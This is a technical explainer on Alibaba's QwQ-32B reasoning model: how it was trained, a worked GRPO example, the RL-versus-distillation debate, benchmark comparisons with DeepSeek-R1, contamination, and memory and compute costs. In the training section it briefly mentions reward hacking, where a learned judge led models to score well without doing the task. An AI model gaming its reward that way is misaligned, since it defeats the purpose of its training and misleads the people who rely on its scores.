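# QwQ-32B: Alibaba's small open reasoning model and its claim to match DeepSeek-R1

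## What QwQ-32B is and how it was trained

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model that anyone may download, with 32.5 billion parameters. The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released it on 5 March 2025, according to LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*. The press release from Alibaba (2025) is dated 6 March because it was already that day in China. In its launch post, the Qwen team claimed performance "comparable to DeepSeek-R1", a model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published in January. The team credited this performance to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training adjusts the model towards those that scored well.

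### Terms and specification

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. It writes one token at a time, and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, determine how probable each possible next token is. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it can try an approach, check the result and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not trained to reason this way, averaged 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%.

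QwQ-32B is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its parameters, about 32 billion, for every token. DeepSeek-R1 has about twenty times as many parameters in total, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into many separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 37 billion active parameters, the ones used for a given token, which is close to QwQ-32B's number.

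Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The most important one here is the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. The two exams each year contain 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the Qwen team samples 64 answers to each problem and reports the average score.

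According to its model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, QwQ-32B has 32.5 billion parameters, of which 31.0 billion lie outside the embedding tables that translate tokens into lists of numbers. Each token passes through 64 layers in turn. The context length, the most text the model can take into account at once, is 131,072 tokens. For prompts longer than 8,192 tokens, the user has to switch on YaRN, a method that stretches an original range of 32,768 tokens by a factor of four and can reduce quality somewhat on shorter texts. Alibaba built QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, meaning one it had trained only to predict text.

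### The training in order

Nearly everything the Qwen team disclosed about the training is in one paragraph of the launch post. The team began with a "cold-start checkpoint", a saved state of the model after brief initial training on worked chains of thought. DeepSeek's trial model R1-Zero skipped this step and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and it wrote chains that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore collected thousands of readable examples and trained on those first.

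QwQ-32B was trained with both supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and reinforcement learning, according to its model card on Hugging Face. *Compact Reasoning*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly states that the model "skipped preliminary fine-tuning", a claim the Qwen team's own account also contradicts. This error credits reinforcement learning with the entire difference between the base model and the finished one.

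The Qwen team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on mathematics and programming. An answer checker compared the model's final result on each mathematics problem with the known solution, and a server ran the model's programs against prepared test cases. These are outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, so a right answer earns full credit even when the reasoning is faulty, and sound reasoning with a slip in the last line earns nothing. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up because its researchers found steps hard to define and hard to judge automatically, and a learned judge encouraged reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well. The Qwen team reported that performance in both fields kept improving throughout this stage.

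A second, shorter stage of reinforcement learning targeted general abilities such as following instructions, suiting human preferences and using tools. According to Alibaba's press release, the rewards came from a general reward model, which is a neural network that grades answers, and from some rule-based checks. The Qwen team reports that a small number of steps was enough to improve these abilities, without significant loss in mathematics or programming. The team's later results for a successor of the same size, published in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), make this plausible. A comparable stage raised that model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 78.4 to 85.0. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 81.9 to 81.4, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 67.2 to 65.7.

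Alibaba left out most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the work. It did not disclose the training problems, the algorithm, the number of steps in either stage, the amount of computation or the source of the reasoning chains used for the cold start. Those chains may have come from an earlier Qwen model, such as QwQ-32B-Preview, or from a stronger model built elsewhere. In the second case, part of QwQ-32B's ability would come from distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

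### One update, worked through

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, uses verdicts of right or wrong to update a model's parameters, and it is simple enough to follow by hand. Alibaba has not published QwQ-32B's algorithm, so GRPO serves here only as an example of how such training can work.

The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer receives a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

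advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the change small, the formula gives no further credit for shifting an answer's probability past a set limit, and it includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 512 answers per step, 16 for each of 32 problems.

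The size of the push depends on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when few of the eight answers are correct. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A large part of the method is therefore choosing problems that the model solves only some of the time.

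The closest documented recipe to QwQ-32B's is that of Qwen3. For its reasoning stage, the Qwen team used GRPO on only 3,995 problems, each with a checker. The team required problems that were absent from the cold-start data, learnable by the cold-started model, as hard as possible within that limit, and spread across many sub-fields. Over 170 steps, the AIME 2024 score of the largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. That model is much larger than QwQ-32B and uses a mixture-of-experts design, so its results are weak evidence of how many steps QwQ-32B needed. They suggest, however, that a short run on a few thousand well-chosen problems can improve performance considerably.

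### Reinforcement learning against distillation

Alibaba's press release calls reinforcement learning "the core technique behind the model". Whether it explains the model's performance is less certain than the wording suggests, partly because DeepSeek had tried something similar on the same base model and got a much weaker result. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experiment that applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, using problems from mathematics, programming and science, with no cold start. On every benchmark reported, the resulting model did worse than a distilled model made by training the same base on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1.

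The table compares those two models with QwQ-32B. DeepSeek reported the scores for the model trained only with reinforcement learning. The other scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* and match DeepSeek's own wherever both teams used the same test. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Training on top of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
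|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only (DeepSeek's experiment) | 47.0 | – | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Distillation only (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | 72.6 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Cold start, then RL (QwQ-32B) | 79.5 | 69.5 | 98.0 | 65.6 |

In the last row, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, beats the distilled model by 7 points on AIME 2024 and by 20 on AIME 2025. The comparison is not controlled, so it can't show that DeepSeek's finding was wrong. DeepSeek deliberately gave its distilled models no reinforcement learning, and wrote that adding it could improve them substantially. QwQ-32B had both a cold start and reinforcement learning. If its cold-start data came from a stronger model, the main difference between the two models is that QwQ-32B received an additional stage of training. The training problems and the amount of computation also differed, but nobody outside Alibaba can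 tell by how much.

The models in the first and last rows differ by more than 30 points on AIME 2024, even though both were trained with reinforcement learning on the same base model. Something else in Alibaba's recipe must account for the gap, whether the cold start, the choice of problems or the scale of the run.

Alibaba did not publish the cold-start checkpoint's score, so the contribution of reinforcement learning can only be estimated roughly from other models. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of an early version of DeepSeek-R1 by 15 points, from 59.0 after its cold start to 74.0. The largest Qwen3 model also gained 15 points, as described above. If QwQ-32B was similar, reinforcement learning added substantially to a model that could already solve more than half of the problems. Both of those models are larger, though, and the true gain for QwQ-32B could be much higher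 or lower.

The Qwen team later ran the controlled comparison that is missing here, but on a smaller model. It took one checkpoint with 8 billion parameters and trained it further in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to each token. This raised the score from 55.0 to 74.4 and took 1,800 GPU hours. A likely reason is that the teacher provides information about every token, while an outcome reward provides only one number for a whole answer.

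This result is evidence that reinforcement learning is not the best way to make a small model reason when a stronger teacher exists. It does not remove the need for reinforcement learning in training the teachers. The Qwen team still used it to train its largest models and its next dense 32-billion-parameter model, then used those models as teachers. DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation is economical, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

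### What reinforcement learning adds

In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, the Qwen team also measured the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning made the model succeed more often, but this share stayed at 90.0%. Distillation raised it to 93.3%.

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether this holds in general. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set off much of the argument. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which checks answers automatically, as in QwQ-32B's first stage. They measured results by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right. This can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, but its chance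 of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. Their models included Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest of which is the base of QwQ-32B. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems. A distilled model, however, outperformed its base at every number of attempts.

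With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. The researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest AIME 2024 problems that the models had solved, and found a valid chain from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, which is a small sample. Luck is a less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program hardly ever passes a full set of tests by accident. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference, where the paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award, Yue and colleagues added that the pattern also held for Magistral-medium, which they described as close to the frontier in reasoning. They left open whether much longer training would change the result.

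Several replies report cases in which it does change, usually on tasks that the base model cannot do at all. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that reads images on mazes. The base model never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained version solved about 10% of those with two turns. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a larger jump on a family of synthetic problems, from no full solution in 128 attempts to all of them solved. That training ran in stages, presumably because an outcome reward alone would have given the model nothing to learn from, as in the top row of the GRPO table. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that the model already manages the simple steps and that training teaches it to combine them into chains it never produced before. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), a model's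 range can shrink early in training, as it concentrates on what already works, and widen again if training goes on long enough.

These findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) supports Yue and colleagues' view that current methods mainly preserve the base model's range. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. Training makes success more reliable on tasks well within that limit and may produce new abilities on tasks near it. The debate continued in June 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title is a reply to Yue and colleagues.

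The more cautious reading seems more likely for QwQ-32B. Its first stage covered mathematics and programming, where Yue and colleagues found no widening, and the clearest counterexamples come from mazes and invented puzzles. But the studies do not settle the matter. The RL-trained Qwen2.5 models in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests had no cold start, and testing QwQ-32B properly would require comparing it with its own cold-start checkpoint, which Alibaba has not released. The difference is small for most users, because someone who asks a model a question once and cannot check the answer gains little from a base model that gets it right in one attempt out of fifty.

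## Does QwQ-32B match DeepSeek-R1?

On the tests that Alibaba chose, QwQ-32B does about as well as the version of DeepSeek-R1 released in January 2025. Across a broader set of tests, R1 is somewhat ahead, mainly on factual knowledge and multilingual tests. There is little published evidence on whether the two models are equally useful for work.

Alibaba's wording does not specify how closely QwQ-32B's scores should match R1's. The launch post claims performance "comparable" to R1's. The press release also claims comparable performance to "other larger cutting edge models" and includes the original R1 in its results. The Hugging Face model card makes a more modest claim of "competitive performance" against R1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini.

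### The launch table

Alibaba compared the models on five tests at launch. *Compact Reasoning* lists these scores:

| Test | What it measures | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.5 | 79.8 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4 | 65.9 | 53.8 |
| LiveBench | Mixed problems in mathematics, coding, reasoning and data analysis | 73.1 | 71.6 | 59.1 |
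| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.9 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| BFCL | Calling external functions correctly | 66.4 | 60.3 | 62.8 |

R1 is ahead on two tests and QwQ-32B on three. Both models beat o1-mini by around 10 points or more on the first three tests, so the small differences between R1 and QwQ-32B are not just due to the tests being too easy to separate models.

The AIME gap of 0.3 points is about a tenth of one problem out of 30, well within sampling error. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on new mathematics contests, treats each answer as an independent trial, so an accuracy of p over N answers has variance p(1 − p)/N. With 64 answers to each of 30 problems, N is 1,920, and QwQ-32B's standard error is √(0.795 × 0.205 / 1,920), or 0.9 points. The 95% margin is about 1.8 points either way, six times the gap between the models. This margin covers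 only the randomness in sampling answers, and a different set of 30 problems could shift the gap by more.

Several of the other gaps are also smaller than the differences between the scores Alibaba itself has published for the same model on the same test. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, published later in 2025, gives R1 56.9 on BFCL instead of 60.3 and 64.3 on LiveCodeBench instead of 65.9, and gives QwQ-32B 72.0 on LiveBench instead of 73.1. The tests may have changed, or the team may have run them differently. Either way, a lead of one or two points in the launch table is weak evidence that one model is better.

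Alibaba's choice of tests matters more than the noise in the scores. None of the five mainly tests knowledge or covers languages other than English in any depth. Alibaba also left out GPQA Diamond, a science test that DeepSeek had used in January.

### Twenty-three benchmarks

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* allows a broader comparison of QwQ-32B and R1, although the Qwen team did not set them against each other. It compared R1 with its largest new model and QwQ-32B with a smaller one, using the same 23 benchmarks both times. The table shows the R1 and QwQ-32B scores side by side. AlignBench and WritingBench use a ten-point scale, Codeforces is a rating like those used in chess, and the rest run from 0 to 100.

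| Benchmark | What it measures | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 90.0 | **92.9** |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 65.6 | **71.5** |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 88.4 | **91.8** |
| LiveBench | Mixed problems | **72.0** | 71.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | **83.9** | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard | Answers to difficult user requests | 89.5 | **92.3** |
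| AlignBench | Answers to user requests in Chinese | 8.70 | **8.76** |
| Creative Writing v3 | Fiction | 82.4 | **85.5** |
| WritingBench | Writing of many kinds | **7.86** | 7.71 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | **98.0** | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.5 | **79.8** |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 69.5 | **70.0** |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | 76.8 | **78.7** |
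| AutoLogi | Other logic puzzles | **88.1** | 86.1 |
| BFCL | Function calling | **66.4** | 56.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 62.7 | **64.3** |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 1982 | **2029** |
| Multi-IF | Instructions in 8 languages | **68.3** | 67.7 |
| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 69.7 | **82.7** |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in 14 languages | 80.9 | **86.4** |
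| MT-AIME2024 | AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 68.0 | **73.5** |
| PolyMath | Mathematics in 18 languages | 45.9 | **47.1** |
| MLogiQA | Logic questions in 10 languages | **75.5** | 73.8 |

R1 is ahead on 15 benchmarks and QwQ-32B on 8. That count is weak evidence, because 23 coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The sizes of the leads are more informative. On the 20 benchmarks scored from 0 to 100, R1 is ahead by 1.6 points on average, and the two models are within two points of each other on 11. R1 leads by more than three points on INCLUDE, GPQA Diamond, MMMLU, MT-AIME2024, C-Eval and Creative Writing, while QwQ-32B leads by that much only on BFCL.

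QwQ-32B and R1 are level on the original AIME 2024 problems, but when the same problems appear in 55 languages, R1 loses 6.3 points and QwQ-32B loses 11.5. The mathematics is unchanged, so QwQ-32B's larger loss must come from its weaker command of some of the languages. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen2.5 family supports 29 languages, so at least 15 of the 44 in INCLUDE are unsupported.

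Individual rows warrant caution. The report is Alibaba's own, and the Qwen team took some rival models' BFCL scores from that test's public leaderboard. The team used the higher score where the leaderboard had two for a model, one for each way of presenting the functions. It tested models missing from the leaderboard in only one of those ways. QwQ-32B's largest lead is on this test, which has the least uniform procedure. The lead is probably real, since it also appears in the launch table and Alibaba trained the model to use tools, but its size is uncertain. The team also ran only a tenth of the questions in INCLUDE and MMMLU. A 13-point lead on INCLUDE would probably remain in a full run.

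### Do fewer parameters explain the knowledge gap?

R1 has far more total parameters than QwQ-32B, which gives it more room for facts that only a few questions need. It has only slightly more active parameters, so the two models should be almost equal in knowledge if knowledge depended on active parameters.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for base models, which show how much of the gap existed before reasoning training. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3 Base. SuperGPQA, in the table below, tests graduate-level knowledge across many fields.

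| Base model | Parameters | SuperGPQA | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 26.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 30.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base of QwQ-32B) | 32 billion | 33.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 39.8 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (base of R1) | 671 billion | 41.5 | 75.2 |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, both scores rise with each increase in model size. The base models of R1 and QwQ-32B were already 10.8 points apart on INCLUDE, which is most of the 13-point gap between the final models.

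Size explains only part of the gap. Qwen3-32B is the same size as Qwen2.5-32B, but Alibaba trained it on twice as much text and about four times as many languages. It closes more than three quarters of Qwen2.5-32B's gap to DeepSeek-V3 on SuperGPQA and about a third on INCLUDE. Better training data can therefore make up for much of a model's smaller size on academic subjects, but for less of it on regional knowledge.

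GPQA Diamond does not fit the pattern. On GPQA, the wider set of science questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 48.0 and the base version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 41.9. Either R1 gained its lead on the science questions during later training, or the base scores are a poor measure of what the models had learned. QwQ-32B's smaller parameter count is therefore a doubtful explanation for its weakness in science, though a good one for its weakness in regional knowledge.

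### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, ran its own tests of QwQ-32B. Design for Online's page *Qwen* lists the results as 78% on AIME, 63.1% on LiveCodeBench, 95.7% on MATH-500 and 59.3% on GPQA Diamond. The first two are within two points of Alibaba's figures and the third is slightly lower, but the GPQA Diamond score is 6.3 points below the 65.6% in Alibaba's report. That gap might come from differences in the prompt, the sampling settings or how the evaluator extracts the answer. It can't come from the choice of questions, because both evaluators used the same 198.

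R1's score on the same test is more reliable. The research group Epoch AI checked developers' reported GPQA Diamond scores against its own runs and measured 71.7 for R1, where DeepSeek had reported 71.5. It also came close to Alibaba's figure for Qwen 3, measuring 70.7 where Alibaba had reported 71.1. Epoch AI included only one model per laboratory, so it did not check QwQ-32B. Together, these results put R1's lead in science somewhere between 6 and 12 points. The upper figure combines runs by two evaluators with different procedures, so the lower one is the safer estimate.

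Such a lead affects some rankings more than others. According to Artificial Analysis' *QwQ 32B vs. Qwen Chat 72B*, the company's overall index combined seven tests in March 2025. Three of them (GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam) draw heavily on knowledge. A ranking based on that index would favour R1 more than Alibaba's five launch tests do, even if every score were accurate.

The AIME 2025 result also has some outside support. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME 2025 (Pass@k and Voting Metrics)*, a collection of published results, lists a December 2025 test in which QwQ-32B averaged 70%; Alibaba reported 69.5%. This close agreement is partly luck, because the distilled model that DeepSeek made from the same base scored 55.9% in the same test, about six points more than in Alibaba's report.

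### Usefulness in work

Most of these tests use self-contained questions with short answers that a program can check. Real work usually involves longer products and vaguer requirements. *V-GameGym* (2025) is a little closer to that, since it has models write small games in Pygame, a Python library, and scores both the code and the visual result on 2,219 tasks. On its leaderboard, QwQ-32B scores 62.6, much closer to R1's 64.6 than to the 51.3 of the distilled model, which has the same size and base as QwQ-32B.

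Alibaba's researchers also used QwQ-32B to prepare the cold start for Qwen3, by having it write candidate solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science. This shows that the model was good enough to help train its successors, but it is weak evidence that it matches R1, because a company has other reasons to prefer its own model. The researchers also filtered the solutions heavily, removing those with wrong answers, substantial repetition, obvious guesswork, a mixture of languages, or a final summary that contradicted the reasoning. They did not report how often each fault occurred.

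The writing and conversation scores in the 23-benchmark table show a similar pattern to the game results. R1 is about three points ahead on difficult user requests and on fiction, and QwQ-32B is slightly ahead on WritingBench. The two models are probably about equal in quality for someone who needs short, checkable answers in English or Chinese. A user who relies on the model's memory for facts, or who writes in a less common language, would do better with R1. Answer length and running cost could also change the choice in either direction.

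### Contamination

Some of QwQ-32B's mathematics scores may reflect memorized test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found strong signs that the training data for the Qwen2.5 family contained test questions, a problem known as contamination. They gave a model the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether it completed the rest word for word. A model that was not trained on the problem should almost never do this.

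| Share of problems completed word for word | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B (from Meta) | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

The 13.3% for AIME 2024 is four problems out of 30. The models also often gave the right answer with part of the question missing. Given only 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly.

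Wu and colleagues then tested how this affects reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when they rewarded answers at random. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that the random rewards had mostly helped the model recall memorized answers. QwQ-32B's score of 98.0 on MATH-500, slightly above R1's 97.3, is therefore one of the least trustworthy results in the comparison.

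These experiments centred on models with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B belongs to the same family and was presumably trained on much the same text, so the problem probably extends to it. QwQ-32B-Preview, the experimental model that preceded QwQ-32B, also looks suspect. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to allow for differences in difficulty. Many leading models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores implied. QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40% better, which the researchers called "extreme contamination".

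The AIME 2025 scores are evidence against part of this objection. Students sat that exam in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1, so R1 cannot have trained on it. R1 scores 9.8 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, and QwQ-32B scores 10.0 points lower. If memorization had raised QwQ-32B's 2024 score much more than R1's, QwQ-32B's score should have dropped further. Contamination may well have inflated both 2024 scores, but it does not seem to explain why they match.

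This reply leaves a gap because Alibaba released QwQ-32B a few weeks after the 2025 exam, so the problems could have reached its training data. Balunovic and colleagues argue that new problems take much longer than a few days to enter training data, but this is less reassuring over several weeks. They also found that versions of 8 of the 30 problems were already online before the exam. These were mostly easy problems, and the researchers judged that they did not affect the overall results. Alibaba and DeepSeek would both have had access to them.

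### Sampling settings

QwQ-32B's scores also depend on how the evaluator's software picks each token from the probabilities that the model assigns. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which can make QwQ-32B repeat itself endlessly. The model card on Hugging Face recommends a temperature of 0.6, which still favours probable tokens but allows others. It also recommends limiting the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and capping the number of candidates at between 20 and 40.

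Other instructions require the software to start the answer with the marker that opens the chain of thought, because otherwise the model may skip its reasoning and do worse. For mathematics, the prompt should ask for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box, and for multiple-choice questions it should specify how to write the chosen letter. Penalizing repeated tokens can stop loops, but a high penalty sometimes makes the model mix languages.

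A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is run and graded. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with about 12,000 questions, Hugging Face lists a score of 69.1 for QwQ-32B, while Design for Online gives 76.4. With that many questions, chance accounts for less than a point of the difference, so the evaluators must have run or graded the test differently.

Alibaba's scores may therefore describe a best case, and users who run the model with other settings may get noticeably worse answers than the launch table suggests. This is a weaker objection to the comparison with R1, because good settings cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. A high score from a careful test tells us more than a low score from a careless one, which may only reflect bad settings. MathArena's procedure is a reasonable standard. Its researchers use each developer's recommended settings without further tuning,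 collect four answers per problem, and check suspiciously short outputs by hand in case a length limit has cut them off.

### R1-0528

QwQ-32B does not match R1-0528, the updated model DeepSeek released in May 2025, less than three months after QwQ-32B. In the December 2025 results on Wizwand, R1-0528 averages 87.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 70% for QwQ-32B. On V-GameGym, R1-0528 scores 75.6, 11 points more than the original R1 and 13 more than QwQ-32B. Any comparison with "DeepSeek-R1" from mid-2025 onwards therefore needs to specify the version.

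Alibaba's later Qwen3-32B beats QwQ-32B on 17 of the 23 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, in *QwQ 32B*, now marks the older model as deprecated and suggests Qwen3-32B instead. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* that a newer small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point behind a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters.

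## What the smaller size saves in memory and computation

QwQ-32B's smaller size saves a lot of memory but little computation, and on hard questions it may save no computation. It needs less memory because it has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters. Computation depends on the number of active parameters, which is nearly the same in both models, and on how much text a model reads in training and writes in its answers.

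The table gives estimates for five of these memory and computation requirements. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which produces the base model.

| Cost | Formula | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the parameters | parameters × bytes per parameter | 65 GB | 671 GB |
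| Memory for the context, per token | given below | 262 KB | 70 KB |
| Computation per token | 2 × active parameters | 65 billion FLOP | 74 billion FLOP |
| Computation in pretraining | 6 × active parameters × training tokens | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Computation per answer | computation per token × answer length | 373 trillion FLOP | 281 trillion FLOP |

The last row uses average answer lengths from a test of science and mathematics questions. These lengths come from Alibaba's hosted version of the model, which may differ from the downloadable one.

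### Memory

Alibaba released QwQ-32B with 16 bits for each parameter, and DeepSeek released R1 with 8 bits. The released version of R1 is therefore ten times the size of QwQ-32B. It would be twenty times the size if both models used the same precision.

This difference determines what hardware can hold each model. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, enough for QwQ-32B with 15 GB to spare. R1 does not fit even on a server with eight H100s, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025).

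Users can shrink either model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits, with some loss of quality. On launch day Willison listed versions of QwQ-32B between 17.2 and 34.8 GB, or about 4 to 9 bits per parameter. Pillay notes in the TIME article *Alibaba’s New Model Adds Fuel to China’s AI Race* that the model can run on a high-end laptop.

R1 can also run outside a data centre. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that costs about $10,000, has a consumer graphics card and runs DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second. R1 has the same architecture and size. At that speed, it would take more than seven minutes to generate the 8,793 tokens of thinking it averaged on competition problems.

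A model also needs memory for its context. For every token so far, each layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, so that it does not have to compute them again. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* gives the size of this store, which for one token is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Hugging Face lists 64 layers and 8 key-value heads for QwQ-32B. The usual head size is 128 numbers, which also fits the figure Zhao and colleagues give for the larger Qwen2.5-72B. At that size and two bytes per number, the keys and values for each token take up 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes. R1 compresses its keys and values to 70,272 bytes per token, so QwQ-32B uses almost four times as much memory for them as R1, despite being the smaller model.

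For a single user, the key-value cache makes little difference to memory use until the context becomes very long. At the full 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 34 GB in QwQ-32B and 9 GB in R1. This brings QwQ-32B's total to 99 GB, too much for one H100, while R1 needs 680 GB.

The memory saving is most valuable to individuals and small organizations, because it shrinks as more people use the model at once. QwQ-32B needs 606 GB less memory than DeepSeek-R1 before any context is added, but 192 KB more for each token of context. The saving is gone once the users' simultaneous conversations total about 3.2 million tokens, which is 24 conversations of full length or about 300 of 10,000 tokens each.

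### Computation per token and in training

A model processes a token using roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, hence the factor of 2 in the formula. Training takes about three times as much computation per token because it also requires calculating how to change each parameter. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of R1, on 14.8 trillion, at a cost of about $5.5 million according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). QwQ-32B's base has slightly fewer active parameters but was trained on more text, so the two pretraining runs took nearly the same computation.

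These formulas are rough. Zhao and colleagues calculate 250 billion FLOP per training token for DeepSeek-V3, 13% more than the formula gives, and 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, 9% less. If QwQ-32B also needs 9% less than the formula gives, R1 needs about 40% more computation per token than QwQ-32B, instead of 14% more. R1's pretraining then also takes slightly more computation, at 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 3.2 × 10²⁴ for QwQ-32B. Either way, the two models need similar amounts of computation, and the difference is far smaller than a factor of twenty.

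Reasoning training took further computation. Epoch AI estimated that R1's took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of its pretraining, according to the news site The Decoder. Alibaba has published no figure for QwQ-32B. By the simple formulas, QwQ-32B took more total computation to develop than R1 if its reasoning training exceeded about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

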